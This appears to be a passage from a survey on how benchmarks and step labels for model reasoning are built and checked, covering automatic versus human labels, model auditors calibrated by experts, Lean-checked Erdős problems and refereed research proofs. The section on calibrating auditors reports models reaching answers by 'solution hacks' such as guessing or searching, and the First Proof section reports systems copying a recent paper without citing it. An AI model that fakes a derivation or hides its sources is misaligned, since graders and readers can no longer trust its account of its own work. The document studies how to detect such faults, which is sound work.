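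Language models helped draft the topics and templates, so people still had to check the formulas. Finance experts first reviewed a shared batch together to agree on standards, then reviewed the rest independently. A wrong formula causes errors in every problem generated from its template, but it needs correcting only once.

The scoring can miss errors in the calculation. Xie and colleagues accept any number within 5% of the reference, because auditors commonly treat smaller differences as immaterial. In the example above, a model that wrongly used simple interest would get a balance of $2,300 and interest of $300. These are 0.7% and 4.8% too low, so both would pass. The score also compares the wording of the steps, which might or might not reveal the mistake.

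FinChain's problems are short, averaging two steps at the basic level and almost four at the advanced level. Experts rated the reasoning and the final answer of 100 model responses, and the two ratings correlated above 0.94. On problems this short, the reference chains seem to add little to the reference answers.

The templates are easy to adapt. *LPDS* (2026), which tests whether models can handle variations of a problem, reuses 100 of them. It narrows the range of some numbers because fine decimal steps allowed too many versions. *RusFinChain* (2026) applies the same method to finance problems in Russian. But templates work only where a known formula gives the answer, so they can't supply references for olympiad proofs.

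### Training on automatic labels and on human ones

Wang et al. and Luo et al. both report that their automatic labels trained a better process reward model than PRM800K did. Luo et al. had two models each write 64 solutions to every problem in a 500-problem sample of MATH, then took a vote on the final answer, weighting each solution by its reward model score.

| Source of the step labels | Gemini Pro, problems solved | Gemma 2 27B, problems solved |
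|---|---|---|
| None (simple majority vote) | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| Math-Shepherd's published labels | 67.2% | 57.4% |
| Rollout labels for every step of Gemini's solutions | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| PRM800K | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| OmegaPRM | 69.4% | 58.2% |

Luo and colleagues' main result is that Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from voting, which reached 67.2% without a reward model. OmegaPRM beat PRM800K by 1.8 points for Gemini Pro and 1.0 for Gemma, or nine and five problems out of 500.

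The comparison with PRM800K also changes several things at once. A version of GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions, while Luo and colleagues labelled solutions by their own Gemini model, so their reward model learned from the kind of text it would later score. They also used nearly twice as many labels. The third row of the table narrows the explanation a little, because its labels were automatic and came from Gemini's own solutions but did no better than PRM800K. The advantage therefore seems to come from OmegaPRM's search or from the volume of data it makes practical.

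Wang and colleagues say the same two differences probably explain their lead. Their labels came from open models like the ones they tested, and they had four times as much data. Both teams leave a thorough comparison of human and automatic labels to future work.

Testing by choice among final answers also favors rollout labels, which reward a step for leading to the right answer. ProcessBench instead tests whether a judge can find the first error. Rizvi and colleagues collected the scores below, which are balanced F1, the metric Hard2Verify also uses.

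| Reward model | Training examples | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K | 250,000 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Skywork-7B | not given | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 440,000 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| SPARE, Qwen2.5-3B | 40,500 | 27.1 | 19.6 | 23.9 |
| SPARE, Llama-3-8B | 40,500 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

The model with human labels leads by at least 20 points on both olympiad-level sets. Part of the lead must come from its base model, Qwen2.5-Math, which is specialised for mathematics, while most of the other base models are not. But Skywork's model is also built on Qwen2.5-Math, and it falls from 53.6 on MATH to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the usual ways of synthesising step labels may not carry over to harder problems.

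Rizvi and colleagues emphasise a different result, that their models accept correct solutions about as often as the model trained on human labels, or more often. On OlympiadBench, for instance, their Llama model accepted 87.6% of the correct solutions, against 87.3% for the model trained on human labels. But it found the first error in only 3.3% of the flawed solutions, against 35.7%.

These experiments support the claim that automatic labels help to train models. Wang and colleagues used their reward model to train Mistral-7B, whose score on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training on final answers alone gave 31.3%. None of the experiments fairly compares automatic labels with human ones. A fair test would have people and programs label the same steps, then train the same model on each set of labels.

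After that training, the reward model was too weak to help choose among the improved model's solutions. Simple voting on the improved model's answers solved 42.3% of the 500 MATH problems, while letting the reward model choose the best solution solved 41.1%. Human step labels also go out of date as the model improves, but a team can replace automatic labels using only computing time.

### Wrong reasons beside acceptable outputs

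Keeping a machine-written solution because its answer is right assumes that the stated reasoning is right too. Evidence from outside mathematics suggests that answers and reasoning can have very different error rates. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang et al., 2026) presents a benchmark built from ten people's long conversations with an AI companion, used with their consent. For each test message, a model decides what the person is referring to and whether the relevant information is in the current exchange, the person's profile or an older conversation, and writes down its reason. Later stages check the messages the model relied on and write a reference reply.

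A model that was not used to build the benchmark then audited 1,533 items and flagged 395 of the written reasons (25.8%). Behnam and colleagues read 40 of the flagged reasons by hand and confirmed a fault in 34. They found no faults in 50 reasons that the model had passed. They estimate that close to a fifth of all the reasons are wrong. The most common fault was claiming that something was missing from the recent messages when it was there.

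A model judge rejected only 7 of the 1,533 reference replies, partly because the audit led Behnam and colleagues to rewrite 19 replies and cut unsupported parts from another 129. The bad reasons did not lead them to change any labels. A separate stage had already checked the messages behind each label against the conversation, so a reply could be acceptable despite a bad reason. Bad reasoning is more likely to undermine a mathematical solution, because the conclusion is supposed to follow from the steps. But anyone who stores machine-written reasoning as a reference, in any field, has to check the reasoning itself.

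RealCompanion also has 3,312 questions that a model helped write, and these fared worse in the audit. In the first version, the auditor found a defect in 51.3% of them, such as an unsupported answer or a badly formed question. A late rewrite of the conversations had changed some facts, so a question might mention Tuesday when the message it cited gave the day as Wednesday. Correcting the wording lowered the defect rate to 39.2%, and replacing items that were still faulty lowered it to 28.8%. The released files pass all 26 of the project's automatic consistency checks, such as whether every cited message exists.

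### Why good training data can make a bad test

Label errors that are tolerable in training add up quickly in a test. At 76% accuracy per step, only about one in five six-step solutions would have every label right if the errors were independent. A perfect judge would disagree with about a quarter of the labels.

Errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. A test with rollout labels would reward judges for sharing the completer's blind spots. On the library solution, a judge would lose a point for rejecting the cancelled 6s and gain one for approving them. Reference chains would have the same problem if the generator and the tested model had learned the same false fact. The generator's style may also matter a little. In the DAG-Math experiments, GPT-4.1 produced closed and correct solutions 16.8% of the time with worked examples from its own model family, and 15.9% of the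 time with examples from another family.

Filtering can also remove the questions that a test needs most. Luo and colleagues dropped questions that were too easy or too hard for their model, because rollouts that all succeed or all fail do little to distinguish good steps from bad ones. That makes sense for training, but a benchmark built this way contains only problems that the generator could already solve, so it can't show how far a stronger model has surpassed the generator.

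Finally, most of these methods still depend on people for the reference answer, and an error in that answer affects every label. If the stored answer is wrong, rollouts from sound steps will miss it and those steps will be labeled incorrect, while steps that lead to the same wrong answer will pass. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs questions with known answers and would have to change to handle open-ended tasks, which rules out most proofs. FinChain's code computes its own answers, but an expert still has to confirm that each formula suits the question.

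## Dividing the work between experts, models and proof checkers

Models can write solutions and labels in bulk, but they make systematic mistakes that other models often share. Several teams have therefore left most of the work to models or programs and kept experts for the decisions that need an expert.

### Correcting a draft one step at a time

For *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), a model drafted each reference chain as a person corrected it. ToolComp is Scale AI's set of 485 questions that a model answers by calling several tools in turn, such as a web search, a calculator or a store of weather records. The drafting model first proposed a plan, which the annotator approved or edited. The model then wrote one step at a time, each with a thought, a choice of tool and an input for that tool. The annotator marked each part correct or incorrect and rewrote whatever was wrong,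 and the model continued from the corrected version.

If a question asks how many days separated two storms and the model's second step looks up the wrong storm, annotators following the PRM800K rules would stop labelling there. A ToolComp annotator instead corrects the search, the model retrieves the right date, and the annotator labels the later steps too. This gives ToolComp a complete reference chain for every question and a total of 1,731 step labels.

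Each correction also produces a pair of steps, the model's faulty one and the person's replacement. Nath and colleagues used these pairs to test models as judges by asking them which step was better. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the 16 models they tested, chose the human version 80% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose it 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

After the first correction, though, the labels describe how the model reasons with expert help, which may be better than how it reasons alone. The chains also tend to follow the model's route, because annotators were told to accept any reasonable step towards the answer.

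For training data, Nath and colleagues used a strong language model instead of human annotators to label the solution steps. Reward models trained on these labels ranked solutions better than ones trained on final answers, by 19% for one set of solutions and 11% for another. They tested the reward models on the questions that people had corrected, so errors in the machine labels could weaken the reward models but not distort the test.

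### Machine data for training, reviewed data for testing

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) divided the work in the same way on a larger scale in *Omanic*, which has 10,296 machine-made questions for training and 967 human-reviewed ones for testing. Each question combines four smaller ones. For example, one full question asks which political party in the country of *Candida*'s author was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose 3 people from 7. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, there are 35 ways to choose, and the party founded in 1933 is Fine Gael.

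Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions from an existing question set and a database of facts. Gu and colleagues then discarded any question that at least two of four small models answered correctly. This filter, like the one for Humanity's Last Exam, raises the share of faulty questions.

People reviewed only the test candidates. Ten trained students spent about 300 hours on 1,172 of them, or roughly 15 minutes each. They checked every smaller question against Wikipedia, wrote out the calculations, and confirmed that the four steps fit together. They corrected what they could and rejected 205 candidates, about one in six. If the training questions are of similar quality, around 1,800 of them would fail the same review. Checking all the training questions would have taken another 2,600 hours.

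The training data still helped. Qwen3-8B's score on the multiple-choice test rose from 26% to 54%, and fine-tuned models gained 7.4 points on average across six other benchmarks. The 26% is about what guessing would give, and Qwen3-8B was one of the four filtering models, so the filter probably lowered its starting score. The gains on the other benchmarks are therefore better evidence that the training worked.

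The reviewed steps show where models fail. Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the first three steps correctly 87% to 91% of the time but the fourth only 68% of the time, even when it had the right answers to the earlier ones. Gu and colleagues conclude that later steps are inherently harder. The filter may also have selected for difficult fourth steps, because the team kept questions whose final answers small models got wrong, and the final answer is the answer to the fourth step.

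### Calibrating a model auditor

A team can also have a model audit every solution and use experts to measure the auditor's mistakes. Suppose a model flags 30% of 10,000 solutions as faulty. Experts review a random sample of the 3,000 flagged solutions and confirm 85% of the flags. They also review a random sample of the other 7,000 and find errors in 5%. The corrected error rate is

0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.255 + 0.035 = 0.29, or 29%.

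Experts need to review both samples. If they had checked only the flagged solutions, the team would have missed about 350 faulty ones and reported 25.5%.

With 200 solutions in each sample, the calibrated estimate has a 95% interval of about ±2.6 points. If the experts reviewed 400 solutions drawn at random from all 10,000, the interval would be ±4.4 points, and they would need roughly 1,200 reviews to match the calibrated estimate. The auditor saves work because it sorts the solutions into two groups, and most solutions within each group get the same verdict from experts.

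The auditor's total can be right even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Ren and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how often models reach a right answer by a "solution hack", such as guessing or searching, instead of deriving it. They gave 300 audited solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry to 21 experts with PhDs. The auditor had flagged 107 of the solutions and passed 193, but the experts did not know which. Each solution went to one expert, who labelled it and later rechecked the label.

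The experts confirmed 67 of the auditor's 107 flags and found 40 hacks among the other 193 solutions. Their total was also 107, but they disagreed with the auditor on 80 of the 300 solutions. A team can report a calibrated rate with some confidence, but it shouldn't store the auditor's verdicts as step labels or references.

Ren and colleagues had deliberately included many flagged solutions in the sample, so the raw share of hacks in it can't be used as the overall rate. The formula corrects for this. In physics, the auditor flagged about 13% of all solutions. Experts confirmed 53.6% of those flags and found hacks in 16.7% of the unflagged solutions, so the estimated rate is 0.13 × 0.536 + 0.87 × 0.167, or about 22%. With the same method, applied separately to each model, the estimate rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from 21% to about 38% in chemistry. In chemistry, the auditor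 agreed with the experts little more often than by chance (kappa 0.16), so it contributed almost nothing to that estimate.

The share of solutions flagged also depends on which model does the auditing. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged about 26% of the same 300 solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. Ren and colleagues used 180 of the expert labels to improve the auditors' instructions and kept 120 for a final test. They combined the three models by majority vote and barred each from judging its own solutions. Agreement with the experts rose from 71.6% to 75.4%, but the panel still missed 39% of the hacks the experts had confirmed.

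They therefore call their published rates lower bounds. This is reasonable where hacks are common, but where hacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber misses and make the rate too high. A team that wants to rank models should calibrate separately for each one, because an auditor may miss more of one model's errors than another's. Having a second expert check some of the solutions would also help, since any mistake by the experts carries over into the corrected rate.

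### When an expert sees the model's draft

An expert who starts from a draft may accept a step that they would not have written. The draft sets the method and the step size, and it may contain a false claim worded so confidently that the reader doesn't check it. One model-generated solution that Ren and colleagues studied included the claim that exhaustive checking had shown a number to be prime. The auditor accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1867. An expert with a quota of drafts to correct might easily have skipped that calculation.

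Small changes in how carefully annotators check a model's draft can matter. Suppose 20% of the draft steps are wrong, and annotators catch 90% of the errors when they work carefully but 75% when they trust the draft. Trusting the draft then raises the share of wrong steps in the finished references from 2% to 5%. If the errors are independent, the share of four-step chains with at least one error rises from about 8% to 19%.

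Ren and colleagues reduced the risk that experts would defer to the auditor by hiding the auditor's verdicts from them. That works for labelling, but an annotator who corrects a draft has to read it. A team can still measure how much annotators defer by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the annotators catch. It can also have experts solve a random subset of problems from scratch and compare their reasoning chains with the corrected drafts. If the corrected drafts contain more errors, the hours saved on drafting may not be worth the loss in accuracy.

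### Problems that a program can grade

Some benchmarks need no reference chain, because a program can check a solution that nobody has seen before. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small core program, checks every inference. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses Lean to grade attempts at 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. A model succeeds by proving either the conjecture or its negation.

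The expert's work comes before any model runs. Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty. The team took 50 of the Lean statements from an open library that Google DeepMind maintains and produced the other 18 with an automatic translation system. Bloom checked each of those 18 against the original problem.

A program called Comparator then checks each submission against a trusted copy of the statement. It rejects any submission that proves only a similar theorem, changes a definition to make the conjecture trivial, or assumes the result as an axiom.

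Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the others resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more. Its attempts cost over $220,000 in total. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the benchmark, people and models had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Later models may train on them, so a fair comparison has to leave out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends.

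Experts still have work to do after the checker accepts a proof. One of the conjectures GPT-6 Astra disproved concerns sets in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4}. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n members is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The checker confirmed the model's counterexample, but Bloom had to reinterpret the argument in terms of lattices to make it easier to understand. Bloom and Adamczewski say that mathematicians have yet to digest the new proofs properly.

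In FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems, a program checks a mathematical object instead of a proof. One problem in the pilot requires a polynomial of degree 23 whose group of symmetries is M23. No known technique can find one, but a program can quickly check a candidate. If a problem requires a construction that works for every whole number, the model submits an algorithm, and the program runs it on large numbers for which nobody has a construction.

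Passing such a test is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but it isn't a proof. Epoch AI tries each checking program on variants of the problem with known solutions, and a mathematician must confirm a model's solution before it counts. Even so, Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

### What these programs can't cover

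Open Problems leaves out most unsolved questions in mathematics, which ask for a proof of a general statement. Its programs also can check a proposed solution but not a proof that none exists. For example, if a problem asks for a polynomial with certain symmetries and no such polynomial exists, no submission can pass. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution that its programs could accept.

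Lean avoids both restrictions, because a model can prove a general statement or its negation. But someone must first be able to express the problem using the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. A model may also find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean, perhaps because the argument relies on a standard result that Mathlib lacks. Epoch AI chose not to use Lean for Open Problems because it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formal translation. Lean also gives no credit for partial results that mathematicians value, such as a proof that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one.

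Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem, from an earlier run by another team, that depends on the word "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. This share may not settle on one value as more numbers are counted. For numbers with an odd number of binary digits, it keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The problem's wording could reasonably refer to the upper value, the lower value, or an exact density, which requires the two to be equal. The model disproved the exact-density version and proved the upper-density version, while the lower-density version remained open.

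Bloom had to make similar choices for FrontierMath Erdős. Where a problem contained several possible questions, he picked the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. Reviewing a statement takes far less time than refereeing a long proof, but a person still has to do it. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) looked at OpenAI's October release four days after it appeared. They reported that 42% of the 372 problems came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

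### Refereeing research proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has experts grade ordinary written proofs. For its second round, in June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) collected ten problems that contributors had solved in their own research without publishing the solutions. Each solution ran to at most eight pages, and another expert refereed it before the test.

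These solutions showed that the problems were solvable, but the referees judged each submission on its own argument, so a different method could pass. One system impressed the referees by solving a problem about randomly driven equations with an approach the contributors had not used.

First Proof ran four AI systems itself and gave each one attempt of up to 24 hours, which produced 39 submissions. The organisers gave the systems animal names to hide their identities and assigned two or three referees to each submission, depending on how intricate it looked. Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days and chose among four grades:

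- essentially flawless, with only stylistic objections;
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct;
- major revisions, for a flaw that needs significant work;
- reject, for a strategy that the referee can't clearly salvage.

If referees were unsure how serious an error was, the organisers asked whether they would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the correction. If so, the grade was minor revisions. Editors then combined the reports into one verdict. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that earned either of the top two grades, which counted as passing.

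The referees also noticed faults that Lean would not detect. Submissions often explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly. Three systems solved a geometry problem by closely following a recent paper by the mathematician who had contributed the problem, and two of them never cited the paper. Those arguments were sound enough to pass, but referees noted that a journal would probably have rejected one of the submissions for the missing citation.

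This kind of grading is expensive. If the referees worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours, or about 12 per submission. At $90 an hour, that comes to about $43,000, nearly five times the roughly $9,100 it cost to run the four systems. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, calls the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom add that referees must repeat it for every new system.

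Referees also disagree. Barkallah and colleagues tested automatic judges on 16 research proofs, which they selected from these 39 submissions by removing those from one error-prone system and then any on which the referees differed. Some of the disagreements may have been minor.

Whether a proof passes depends on what the grader expects it to contain. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives judges separate rules for olympiad proofs and for First Proof. Under the olympiad rules, omitting a difficult argument needed for the result is a substantial error. Under the First Proof rules, the same gap is minor if the solution states the missing claim and gives a plausible route to it. A judge that follows one set of rules will therefore seem too strict or too lenient when evaluated under the other.

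For its third round, in October 2026, First Proof changed its scoring to save referees' time. Correctness scores now run from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof can lose points, while a blank answer gets 0. A submission counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), one system declined to answer five of the ten problems.

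First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. These scores aren't directly comparable with the June results because the problems and the scoring changed. In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees also graded solutions separately for exposition and credit to earlier work, and found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

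### Choosing a division of labour

Outside mathematics, a team usually has no equivalent of Lean and must settle disputes by reading. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research, has a useful rule. If a model's answer disagrees with the reference, the graders check both against the published question before marking the model wrong, and they apply the decision to every model. In one question, "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N" could mean two things, so the graders accepted either reading as long as the answer stated which one it used.

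The table suggests where to use expert hours for each purpose.

| Purpose | Work for models and programs | Work for experts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Write solutions and step labels in bulk | Review a random sample and build a separate test set | The model learns the generator's repeated mistakes |
| Ranking models | Compare final answers and audit every solution | Verify the reference answers and calibrate the auditor for each model | The auditor is more lenient towards some models |
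| Diagnosing errors | Draft solutions one step at a time | Correct each step, and solve some problems without seeing a draft | Experts defer to the draft |
| Research-level mathematics | Check formal proofs or constructed objects | Confirm that the formal statement matches the question, and referee proofs that no program can check | The program checks a different question from the intended one |
| Fields without proof checkers | Flag suspect steps and disagreements with the reference | Label a sample without seeing the flags, and settle disputes from the wording of the question | Experts disagree, or share an error with the reference |
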